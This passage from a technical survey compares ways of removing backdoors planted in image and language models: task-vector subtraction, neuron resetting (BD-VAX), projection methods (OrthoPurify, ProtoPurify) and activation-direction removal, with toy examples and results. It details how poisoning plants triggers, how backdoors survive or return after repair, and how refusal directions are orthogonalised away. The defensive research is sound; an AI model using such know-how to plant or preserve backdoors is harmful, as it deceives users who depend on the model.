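3. Take the difference, $\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$, as an estimate of the trigger vector.
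4. Subtract a scaled version from the suspect model, $\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau_t$, trying several values of $\alpha$ and choosing the best on a validation set.

How far the copy's weights move in step 2 depends on how long it trains, not on how strong the original model's backdoor is, so the defender has to search for $\alpha$ instead of setting it to 1.

A toy classifier shows what goes wrong at either end of the search. It computes a score for each image and labels the image "banana" if the score is positive. The image contributes $+3$ if it shows a banana and $-3$ if it doesn't. The model adds a bias $b$ to every score, and also adds $t$ if the trigger is present. The backdoored weights are $(b, t) = (0, 8)$, so a picture of a dog with the trigger scores $-3 + 0 + 8 = 5$ and the model labels it "banana".

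Now fine-tune a copy on triggered images labelled "banana". The copy can fit them by raising $t$, but also by raising $b$, because nothing in the forget set penalises calling everything a banana. Let the estimated trigger vector be $(0.5,\ 2)$. Subtracting it $\alpha$ times gives these scores:

| $\alpha$ | Weights $(b, t)$ | Dog with trigger | Banana, clean | Banana with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
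| 0 | (0, 8) | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 | (−0.5, 6) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | (−1.5, 2) | −2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | (−2.5, −2) | −7.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | (−3.5, −6) | −12.5 | −0.5 | −6.5 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the backdoor still works, and at $\alpha = 3$ the model gets every answer right. At $\alpha = 7$ it no longer recognises clean bananas, because the 0.5 in the vector has lowered the bias too far. With perfect disentanglement that number would be 0, and subtracting the vector would not cause errors on clean images at any scale.

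In the row for $\alpha = 5$, the ASR is zero and clean accuracy is perfect, but the trigger now pushes the model *away* from "banana", so it gets a triggered banana wrong. A defender who tracks only ASR and clean accuracy would accept any $\alpha$ between 2 and 6, although the repair is fully correct only between 2 and 4.4.

### Results with a known trigger

The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. Abdelraheem and colleagues first fine-tuned the image half of a small CLIP model on three datasets, poisoning 3% of the examples. The triggers were a square of random noise (the BadNet attack), faint noise over the whole image (Blended) and a slight warping (WaNet). The forget sets had 2,000 images.

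TBAR brought the ASR from above 91% to below 2% in all nine combinations, and the model kept about 96% of its clean accuracy on average. That percentage understates the loss, because the pretrained model could already do much of the task. On ImageNet with the noise square, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 59.58% to 67.23%, and TBAR lowered it to 63.85%, so the model lost 44% of what it had gained from fine-tuning. With the warping attack on CIFAR100, it lost about 4% of the gain.

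In that warping experiment, changing $\alpha$ by 10% in either direction hardly affected the result, so the search for $\alpha$ need not be very precise. A larger forget set did not clearly improve the result, and mixing clean images into the set made the trade-off worse.

A larger experiment trained all of CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, with captions about bananas as the target. It also tested BadCLIP, a patch that the attacker optimises against CLIP. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent, for the larger of two models. CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, while TBAR used 1,500 triggered pairs.

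| Model | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.76 / 99.94 | 74.76 / 99.80 | 74.83 / 99.97 |
| After CleanCLIP | 68.99 / 1.38 | 69.29 / 0.27 | 70.63 / 0.07 | 70.56 / 73.63 |
| After TBAR, trigger known | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 72.67 / 0.14 |
| After TBAR, trigger estimated | 74.26 / 15.28 | 73.68 / 1.20 | 74.42 / 0.00 | Not possible |

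The comparison with CleanCLIP is not quite fair, because TBAR in the third row had access to the trigger. Gradient ascent, which trains the suspect model itself to do worse on triggered examples, is a closer comparison. It did about as well as TBAR after one or two passes through the data, but further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy. Subtraction is easier to control, because the defender computes the vector once and can try any number of scales without retraining.

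The vectors also transferred between models. One computed from the ImageNet model removed the same kind of attack from models trained on two other datasets, even where the attacker's target label was different, and reduced the ASR to about 5% or less. But in the worst case, a faint-noise trigger on the scene dataset SUN397, the vector also removed most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 74.81% to 62.91%, close to the pretrained model's 61.46%.

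### When the defender has to guess the trigger

When they don't have the trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstruct a substitute using DECREE, an existing tool. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent all images in nearly the same way. They stamp this pattern on clean images, see which class the model predicts, and build the forget set from the pattern and that class.

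The substitute is only approximate, which complicates the choice of $\alpha$. The researchers noticed that the real ASR kept falling after the substitute's ASR had reached zero, so they keep raising $\alpha$, typically for 10 more steps, and stop early if clean accuracy drops below a set share of its original value.

This method worked well for two of the four attacks on the larger model. With the noise square, the model still gave the attacker's label to 15.28% of triggered images, and a defender with only the substitute could not have measured this. The method could not be used against BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. On the smaller model, the attack success rate fell below 1% for the other three attacks, but clean accuracy fell by as much as six points.

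Guessing the attacker's class can also fail. For a trigger made of faint waves, the reconstructed pattern made the backdoored model predict "television", but a clean CLIP model made the same prediction. The researchers found the true class, "banana", by looking for the class whose scores differed most between the two models. This check requires a clean reference model, which the basic method does not need.

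### Subtracting someone else's backdoor

If vectors transfer between models, a defender might not need the attacker's trigger. The defender could plant their own backdoor, compute its vector and subtract that. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested this on merged models in *Backdoor Vectors*. Merging adds the task vectors of several fine-tuned models to one set of pretrained weights, so a single malicious contributor can pass a backdoor to the merged model.

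Their backdoor vector is the difference between two models fine-tuned on the same task, one with poison and one without:

$$BV = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

TBAR estimates something similar without the clean twin. Adding one backdoor vector often strengthened another attack. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in trigger position or random seed, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks. The vector of a simple fixed-patch attack strengthened BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, but BadMerging's vector did not strengthen the fixed-patch attack.

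The defence uses this overlap by training a backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger and subtracting its vector during merging. Pawlak and colleagues merged one BadMerging model with nine clean ones and subtracted the defender's vector at half strength. On CIFAR100 the ASR fell from 27.29% to 11.10%, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet it fell from 84.01% to 50.74%. Clean accuracy dropped by about 0.7 points in both cases. The ASR stayed above 99% against a strengthened version of the attack on the ImageNet task. Pawlak and colleagues describe the defence as a simple baseline, which seems right.

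Their similarity measurements help explain the weak result. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.50 to 0.67 between BadMerging vectors and simple-patch vectors. When two vectors have similarity $c$, subtracting the best multiple of one from the other leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the other's length. Here that is between 75% and 86%, so most of the attacker's vector remains, although length is only a rough guide to the ASR.

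BadMerging also has an advantage that no choice of vector would remove. Its trigger exploits a weakness that the pretrained model already had, and Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers can work even when every merged model is clean. In that case there is no backdoor in the weight update to subtract. (TBAR did remove BadMerging almost completely from merged models, but with the trigger known, so it could train directly against that weakness.)

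### Using the difference as a map

Li and Kim (2026) compute the same kind of difference for language models in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. Their method, BD-VAX, uses the difference to choose which neurons to reset, rather than subtracting it.

They had reason to look across the whole model, because the backdoor in their poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat was stored redundantly and a repair in one place would have missed the copies elsewhere. Undoing all the weight changes that poisoning had made to the feed-forward layers removed the backdoor, while undoing all the changes to attention did not. But undoing the feed-forward changes in a run of consecutive layers had no effect until the run reached 12 of the model's 32 layers. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the feed-forward updates between layers.

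BD-VAX makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair trains on 500 clean examples plus poisoned versions of them, with a trigger and target behaviour invented for that pair. The other trains on the clean examples alone. Whatever the original attacker planted is in both copies and largely cancels out in the difference $\Delta_i$, so the method needs no clean reference model. Each neuron $j$ then gets a score:

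$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. The first term measures how much poisoning changes the neuron on average, and the second, weighted by $\lambda = 0.01$, measures how much the changes agree across pairs. In a test on one refusal backdoor, ranking by size alone left an ASR of 10.26%, ranking by agreement alone left 77.04%, and the full score left 10.66%. Finding the backdoor therefore depends almost entirely on the size term, although the full score preserved slightly more of the model's general ability.

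When the defender can edit the full model, BD-VAX resets the highest-scoring neurons to random values (3% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion one). It then fine-tunes the model for five passes over about 200 clean examples. The fine-tuning makes BD-VAX a borderline case for this report, because it takes gradient steps on the model that goes back into use. It is necessary because the reset neurons add noise until they are trained.

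Averaged over five attacks on the smaller model, BD-VAX lowered the ASR from 28.16% to 2.10% for backdoors that make the model insult the user, and from 82.01% to 6.67% for those that make it refuse ordinary requests. On the larger model, the refusal backdoors still had an ASR of 26.46% after treatment. Fine-tuning alone on the same clean examples did not help, so the resetting matters. It is unclear how much of the backdoor the resetting removes by itself, because Li and Kim test the model only after both steps.

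The neurons that BD-VAX found were specific to the behaviour rather than the trigger. Neurons chosen with one insult backdoor also worked against four other insult backdoors with different triggers. Against a refusal backdoor, they lowered the ASR only from 98.84% to 84.26%, whereas neurons chosen for refusal lowered it to 7.54%. A defender may therefore not need to guess the trigger, but still has to guess roughly what behaviour the attacker wanted.

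### When one vector is too coarse

Subtracting a single vector applies the same strength $\alpha$ to every matrix in the model. If the backdoor is strong in a few layers and absent from the rest, a scale large enough to remove it from those few layers changes the others needlessly. The vector also contains everything the copy learned from the forget set, including changes unrelated to the trigger. *Beyond Task Vectors* (2024) criticizes plain addition and subtraction more generally for not accounting for the error they introduce.

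The damage should be worst where the backdoor and ordinary behaviour depend on the same parts of the model, as is likely with Zeng and colleagues' mixed features, which clean inputs also activate. Subtraction might also make a language model refuse too much. If a copy trains only on triggered harmful questions with compliant answers, it could learn to comply in general, much as the toy model learned to call everything a banana, and subtracting the resulting vector could then reduce compliance in general. How often this would happen is unknown, because TBAR's results are all on image models and Pawlak and colleagues leave language models to future work.

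Some methods also compare weights but edit them more selectively. *Plato's Form* (2026) first identifies the affected layers, then suppresses only the components that match known backdoors. Yang and colleagues look for hijacked directions inside the weight update.

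## How are backdoor directions found and projected out of each weight matrix?

A defender can remove a few directions from each matrix separately instead of subtracting a single vector from the whole model. This requires a rule for telling the backdoor's directions from the useful ones. The mixed results in *ProjLens* showed that size is not a good rule.

Two methods from 2026 instead compare the suspect update with a reference. OrthoPurify, by Yang and colleagues, uses a harmless update as the reference and removes the directions found only in the suspect one. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, uses known backdoors and shrinks the pieces of the suspect update that resemble them.

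### Measuring how far two updates agree

Each piece of an update responds to one input direction, written $v$ in the first section. All combinations of the directions from the ten largest pieces form a subspace, which contains the inputs to which the update responds most strongly.

Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used, up to ten pairs. An angle near 0° means that both updates respond to that direction, and an angle near 90° means that only one does.

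OrthoPurify carries out the following steps for every weight matrix in the part of the model that the attacker could have trained.

1. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the suspect matrix $W$ to get $\Delta W$. Put the input directions of its ten largest pieces in the columns of a matrix $V$.
2. Fine-tune the *pretrained* model on 64 clean examples for eight steps. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the result, and put the ten leading input directions of this harmless update in $V_{\text{ref}}$.
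3. Compute the SVD of the product, $V^\top V_{\text{ref}} = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$. This gives all ten angles at once. Each column of $P$ is a recipe for combining the columns of $V$ into the suspect update's direction for that pair.
4. Mark the directions whose angle exceeds 50°, and collect them as the columns of a matrix $D$.
5. Replace $W$ with $W' = W - \Delta W D D^\top$.

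Because $D$ multiplies the update on the right, the edit changes which inputs the update responds to. The edit applies only to the update, so the matrix returns to its pretrained behaviour along the marked directions.

### A small example

Take a matrix with three inputs and two outputs, and keep two directions instead of ten. Let the pretrained and suspect weights be

$$W_{\text{pre}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2 & 6 \\ 3 & 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 6 \\ 3 & 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

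The third input is 0 for clean images and 1 when the trigger is present. The two rows of $\Delta W$ are perpendicular, so we can read its SVD directly from them. The singular values are 10 and 5, with input directions $v_1 = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (0.6,\ 0,\ -0.8)$. Both directions mix the useful first input with the third.

Suppose a few clean training steps give a harmless update that responds to the first and second inputs, with directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Then

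$$V^\top V_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosines are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. The second column of $P$ gives the marked direction, $0.6\,v_1 - 0.8\,v_2 = (0, 0, 1)$, which is the trigger's input. Projecting it out of the update gives

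$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2 & 6 \\ 3 & 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The clean input $(1, 1, 0)$ produces $(11, 4)$ before and after the repair. The triggered input $(1, 1, 1)$ produced $(17, 1)$ before the repair and produces $(11, 5)$ after it. The remaining difference of 1 in the second output comes from the pretrained matrix, which already responded slightly to the third input.

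Deleting the largest singular piece instead would have reduced the update to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which loses the useful 8 and keeps part of the response to the trigger. Neither piece is the backdoor by itself, and the comparison with a harmless update is what shows how to combine them. The repair has a limit, though. Clean training would have changed the response to the second input, the suspect update never did, and projection does not add the missing change.

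### Direction hijacking

Yang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which caption images and answer questions about them. They fine-tuned only the adapter, using 3,000 examples, to make the models output "you have been hacked lol" when a trigger was present. Usually 10% of the examples contained the trigger, but some attacks needed up to 30%.

Four of the six attacks, BadNet, Blended, WaNet and ISSBA, replace the whole answer with this phrase. The first three use the kinds of trigger already described. ISSBA hides a short string in each image, so the trigger differs from image to image. The other two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, use a patch and insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

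Yang and colleagues compared the five largest pieces of each poisoned LLaVA update with those of the update from a fully trained clean model. For each of the six attacks, most angles between the two sets of pieces were below 30° and one was above 70°. The pieces were almost the same size with and without poison. The researchers conclude that a backdoor takes over a direction that clean training would have used for the task, rather than adding a piece to the update. They call this "direction hijacking".

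The small angles are strong evidence that the poisoned and clean runs learned much the same thing, because two random five-dimensional subspaces in a space with a thousand or more dimensions are almost perpendicular. The large angle is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because any direction unrelated to the clean update would produce one, including a direction that encodes a harmless skill the clean model did not learn.

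A control experiment tested whether the marked directions matter more than others. OrthoPurify marked three to seven of the ten directions in each subspace, depending on the attack. The researchers compared removing these with removing the same number chosen at random from the same subspace, and with removing the same number that best matched the clean update. The table shows the ASR on LLaVA's captions, in percent.

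| Attack | Directions removed | Marked | Random, mean of five runs | Best matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3 | 0 | 70.7 | 83.79 |
| Blended | 5 | 0 | 58.5 | 72.07 |
| WaNet | 4 | 0 | 60.2 | 0 |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0 | 60.0 | 93.36 |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0 | 42.7 | 4.49 |

The marked directions accounted for only 3% to 15% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries). The best-matched directions accounted for more in every case, and removing them also made the captions worse.

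The results with randomly chosen directions vary widely between runs. For TrojVLM, the standard deviation was 49 points around a mean of 60%, which is only possible if three runs left the backdoor fully working and two removed it completely. That pattern fits a backdoor that depends on a single direction, which a random choice of five out of ten would include about half the time. If so, some of the other marked directions may be unrelated to the backdoor.

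### Necessary but not sufficient

The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping only the marked directions and discarding the rest of the update, and the ASR was low. The marked directions are necessary for the backdoor and mostly separable from the model's ordinary abilities, but they are not sufficient. The backdoor also relies on directions that the model uses for its task. This would explain why removing the best-matched directions also stopped WaNet and ISSBA but considerably reduced caption quality.

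The result is enough for a repair, which only has to break the backdoor somewhere. But it contradicts the idea in Yang and colleagues' overview of the method that the hijacked directions encode the backdoor exclusively. Projection cuts a connection and leaves the other parts of the backdoor in the weights, where later training might reconnect them.

### Why a barely trained reference may be enough

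Eight training steps can be enough because OrthoPurify uses only the directions of the reference model's update. With plain gradient descent, the update after $T$ steps is

$$\Delta W_T = \eta\,(G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_T),$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Further training makes this sum longer, and multiplying a matrix by a positive number does not change its singular directions. If the gradients mostly agree, the sum points the right way almost immediately.

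The gradients do not agree perfectly, because each one comes from a different small batch. Let $M$ be the gradient averaged over all possible batches, and let $E$ be the error left after averaging $T$ of them. The size of $E$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so going from two steps to eight halves it. Wedin's theorem, a standard result about SVD, then limits the angle $\Theta$ between the estimated subspace and the true one:

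$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\sigma_k(M) - \sigma_{k+1}(M)}.$$

Here $\sigma_k(M)$ is the smallest singular value whose direction is included in the subspace, and $\sigma_{k+1}(M)$ is the largest one whose direction is left out. If the two are nearly equal, a little noise can swap their directions, and the bound is useless.

This argument applies only to the first few steps, while the weights have hardly moved. The evidence that a long training run ends up moving in the same directions is empirical. For every attack, the directions marked using a two-step run had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those marked using the fully trained clean model. In a separate test on four attacks, one step brought the ASR to 0%, but the clean scores took two steps to stabilise. Eight clean examples were enough in place of 64.

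The clean examples don't have to come from the attacker's dataset, but a mismatch lowers caption quality somewhat. For BadNet, the CIDEr score was 125.85 when the clean examples came from the same dataset, COCO. It was 111.80 with images from Flickr30k, and 112.03 with COCO images but much shorter captions. The ASR was 0% in all three cases. A poor reference seems to make the method remove too much rather than too little, as we'd expect, since it removes whatever doesn't match the clean examples.

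### How well OrthoPurify works

In the main experiments, OrthoPurify lowered the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. The table gives the range of ASRs, in percent, over the six attacks. Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP are pruning methods from image classification, which a later section explains.

| Defence | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
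|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.64–100 | 92.29–99.80 | 95.70–100 | 96.78–100 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 28.32–98.44 | 87.50–99.22 | 4.88–96.09 | 0–93.95 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.59–86.91 | 0–97.85 | 1.17–96.88 | 0–99.80 |
| ANP | 8.80–86.00 | 0.20–99.02 | 95.70–100 | 94.92–100 |
| CLP | 0.98–59.77 | 4.10–94.34 | 93.95–100 | 93.36–100 |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other defences left the ASR above 90% in 44 of their 96 results. Some of those failures are weak evidence against the ideas behind the defences. On Qwen3-VL's captions, ANP left the ASR unchanged to two decimal places for all six attacks, so the adapted version probably never altered the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. It was much slower than OrthoPurify, taking about 25 minutes in the BadNet captioning test compared with 46 seconds.

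*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) offers a reason why clean fine-tuning often fails. It analyses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that restricts each update to a few directions, on an already poisoned linear classifier. LoRA suppresses the backdoor only if the update is strong enough to change the classifier's decisions and its main directions serve the clean task and barely overlap with those the backdoor responds to. An update that is small compared with the poisoned weights fails the first condition. Projection does not have to outweigh the backdoor, because it deletes the part of the weight update that carries it.

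A score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, because each test used 512 images. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the exact phrase appeared in the output. They show a few examples in which the repaired model describes triggered images properly, but their main tables do not score its answers on such images.

The method also worked when the attacker had trained more than the adapter. It cut the ASR from 100% to 0% for both attacks tested on LLaVA with all 7 billion parameters fine-tuned. It did slightly less well against BadVision, which plants the backdoor in the image encoder. The ASR fell from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73%, and the CIDEr score rose from 121.09 to 123.12.

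### What it costs, and what the defender cannot see

Clean scores rose in 15 of the 24 main experiments and fell in nine. The largest fall was on LLaVA's question answering after the VLOOD attack, from 70.18 to 61.39. Fine-Pruning also reached 0% there and kept a slightly higher score, 64.32. On a smaller Qwen3-VL model outside the main experiments, repairing a BadNet backdoor lowered the caption score from 62.57 to 55.01.

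Yang and colleagues suggest that removing hijacked directions often restores performance that the poisoning had damaged. The best example is LLaVA under the TrojVLM attack, where the caption score rose from 107.66 to 130.08. But when they applied OrthoPurify to models with no backdoor, it still found directions to remove, and LLaVA's caption score still rose, from 125.23 to 133.07. A modest improvement after a repair therefore doesn't show that the repair undid damage from the backdoor.

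The same test on clean models also showed a loss. LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.03 to 66.93, though both Qwen3-VL scores rose by about two points. Yang and colleagues recommend the method as a routine precaution for models of unknown origin, but this would sometimes lower a clean model's score by several points.

The most important setting is $k$, the number of directions to compare. At $k = 3$, several backdoors kept a high ASR, because the hijacked direction is not necessarily among the three largest. At $k = 10$ and above, the ASR of every backdoor tested fell to 0%. The angle threshold matters much less, since any value from 30° to 70° gave an ASR of 0%.

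The recommended procedure is to start with $k = 10$ and lower it if the clean score drops. But lowering $k$ also lets backdoors survive, and a defender without the trigger cannot measure the ASR to detect them. An attacker who knows about the method can also weaken it by training the backdoor to keep the angles small, as a later section discusses.

### ProtoPurify and the resemblance to known backdoors

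OrthoPurify needs clean examples that resemble the model's task. *Plato's Form* describes a company that repairs customers' models and may not know what task a model performs. ProtoPurify therefore starts with backdoors that the company plants itself.

The first stage happens once, before any customer sends a model. The defender uses public datasets to plant various backdoors in copies of the original base model. The defender then computes a backdoor vector for each by subtracting the weights of a matching clean model, as Pawlak and colleagues do. Averaging about 50 such vectors from one dataset gives a prototype, which should keep what the backdoors have in common and cancel out much of what is specific to each.

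The method worked poorly in a test that skipped subtracting the clean twin and used the poisoned copy's whole update instead. On Emotion, a dataset for classifying the emotion in a text, clean accuracy fell to between 0% and 24.4%. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the ASR remained between 45.9% and 73.5%. The whole update contained ordinary learning as well as the backdoor, so the method removed the wrong directions.

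ProtoPurify computes the suspect model's update from the base model and picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to that update. It then compares the two layer by layer. The similarity is usually low and steady in the early layers, then rises sharply. The method places a boundary at the first layer where the similarity is clearly above that of the lowest layers and the jump from the previous layer is large. It edits only from the boundary upward, because early layers handle basic features of language. The boundary was layer 4 for Emotion and layer 6 for SST-2.

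In each matrix above the boundary, the method splits the update into its singular pieces, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Write $\Delta K$ for the part of the prototype that belongs to this matrix. The score of piece $i$ is

$$c_i = \lvert u_i^\top \Delta K\, v_i \rvert,$$

which is large if the known backdoors also turn inputs along $v_i$ into outputs along $u_i$. If a piece's score is well above the average for the matrix, by a set number of standard deviations, the method multiplies its size by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ deletes the piece, and smaller values leave some of it in place.

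The earlier example shows how this differs from OrthoPurify. Suppose the prototype responds only to the third input:

$$\Delta K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two pieces of the update score 1.8 and 0.8. If the threshold falls between these scores and $\alpha = 0.9$, the first piece shrinks from size 10 to size 1, and the update becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 3 & 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

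The response of 6 to the trigger is nearly gone, but so is the useful 8, and the $-4$ remains. ProtoPurify can only scale existing pieces up or down, whereas OrthoPurify could combine the two pieces to isolate the third input. A real matrix has many more pieces, so one piece usually matters less, but scaling down a piece that mixes a backdoor with useful learning will still remove both.

### ProtoPurify's results

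The experiments used two language models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five text-classification datasets. The BadNet attack inserted a trigger into the text, and BadEdit planted its backdoor by editing weights directly. CBA required several triggers to appear together, and VPI used a topic as its trigger instead of a fixed phrase. When testing on a dataset, the researchers left out all the prototypes they had made from it.

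*Plato's Form* reports a headline ASR below 10%, but only 16 of its 40 classification results meet it. Across the 20 settings for each model, ASR averaged about 10% for Llama3-8B and 14% for Mistral-7B. The best result was 1.6%, and the worst was 33.1%, for VPI on Mistral-7B with a dataset of logical inferences between sentences. Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points, and by 9.6 at most. The figures are not precise enough for close comparisons, since average clean accuracy on SST-2 after repair, for the same four attacks, was 92.5% in the main results and 88.4% in follow-up experiments.

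ProtoPurify was more consistent on text generation. Using the prototypes from the classification tasks, it lowered the ASR of three backdoors in chat models from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. Two of these attacks, DTBA and AutoPoison, were not among the four in the classification experiments, so this is the best evidence that the method can work on an unfamiliar backdoor.

In another experiment, the researchers built prototypes from only ten vectors. The repaired models had an ASR between 5.3% and 11.6% when the vectors came from the same kind of attack as the suspect model's, compared with 23.8% to 37.2% when the researchers chose the vectors at random. A large pool of vectors makes this match less important, but the defense still works best when the defender guesses the attack correctly.

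The method can shrink a selected piece instead of deleting it, but the researchers recommend a value of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1, which removes most or all of the piece. On two clean models, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% and from 92.8% to 90.2%.

### What each method requires

| | OrthoPurify | ProtoPurify |
|---|---|---|
| Original base weights | Needed | Needed |
| Clean examples | 64, ideally from the model's task | Public data, not from the model's task |
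| Known backdoors | Not needed | About 50 pairs of trained copies per dataset |
| Reason to remove a direction | The harmless update lacks it | Known backdoors resemble it |
| Work per suspect model | 46 seconds on one GPU | 5 to 10 minutes, once the prototypes exist |
| Tested mainly on | Models that take images and text | Language models |

Both methods start by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's, so the defender has to know which base model was used, and neither method can find a backdoor that was already in the base model. ProtoPurify also needs a new set of prototypes for each architecture, and that work is much easier to justify for a company with many models to check than for someone with one.

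OrthoPurify can remove a legitimate skill that none of its few clean examples require, and it will miss a backdoor that moves the weights in the same directions as clean training. ProtoPurify will miss a backdoor unlike those in its collection. A defender could use both methods, but no one appears to have tested the combination.

### Has anyone else confirmed the results?

No independent replication of either method appears to have been published. The closest evidence is in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, where Fu and Gao (2026) tested related projections on backdoored LoRA adapters for language models. They cite OrthoPurify but do not list it among the defences they re-ran.

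LoRA writes each update as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so the update's output combines only a few directions, eight in these experiments. For each matrix, Fu and Gao ran 12 instructions with and without added phrases such as the trigger, and found the output direction in which the adapter's response changed most. Projecting that direction out of each matrix lowered the ASR from 60.4% to 0%. Using one shared direction for all matrices of the same output size lowered it only to 24.2%, which supports treating each matrix separately.

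The method worked just as well when the added phrases were harmless, such as ", thank you". Fu and Gao explain that such a narrow adapter turns almost any change to the input into a change mainly along the adapter's strongest output direction. The repair was removing that direction, whether or not it was specific to the backdoor. The directions OrthoPurify marks are different, because they carry little of the update's energy. The result suggests that a projection can reach 0% without identifying the backdoor very precisely.

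Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR returned to between 91.7% and 100% for most of the defences they tested. Projecting out one output direction changes $B$ but leaves $A$ unchanged, so the adapter still detects the trigger in its input, and the first training steps only have to restore the link between that detection and the output. Results after a second pass are less informative, because two passes over the same five examples also planted the backdoor in a clean model.

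They are wrong to group OrthoPurify with defences whose developers measured only the ASR immediately after the repair, because Yang and colleagues also retrained their repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. The backdoor returned much more slowly after OrthoPurify than after Fine-Pruning or CLP, where models regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples. Yang and colleagues infer that the attacker has to rebuild the shortcut from scratch. To show this, they would have to poison a clean model in the same way and find that it learns the backdoor just as slowly, but they did not test one. They also found that the backdoor uses directions OrthoPurify leaves in place, which gives some reason to expect that the repaired model would learn it faster than a clean one.

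## How can a backdoor direction seen in activations be removed from the weights?

OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify need the weights of the original base model. A defender who knows the trigger can work without those weights by running the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the model's activations. The difference gives a direction, which a formula converts into a change to the weights. Karayalçin and colleagues used this approach to study backdoors in image classifiers. Kim and colleagues turned it into NEEDLE, a repair method for language models. Their preprint is still under peer review.

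### Keeping a direction out of the residual stream

NEEDLE builds on weight orthogonalisation, which Arditi and colleagues used in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) to stop models from refusing requests. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}} z^{\text{attn}} + W^{\text{mlp}} z^{\text{mlp}}.$$

Here each $z$ is a vector of activations inside the attention or feed-forward part of the layer, and each $W$ is the matrix that turns those activations into an output. The amount of the stream that lies along a unit direction $b$ is

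$$b^\top h_\ell = b^\top h_{\ell-1} + b^\top W^{\text{attn}} z^{\text{attn}} + b^\top W^{\text{mlp}} z^{\text{mlp}}.$$

Orthogonalisation replaces each $W$ with $W - b\,b^\top W$, the projection from the first section. This makes $b^\top W = 0$, so the last two terms are zero for every input. If the defender edits every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding that starts it, the stream never has any component along $b$, and later layers that relied on that component no longer receive it.

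The weight edit is permanent and does not slow the model down. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) instead steers the activations while the model generates text. This leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the backdoor still works when anyone runs the model without steering.

### Estimating the backdoor direction

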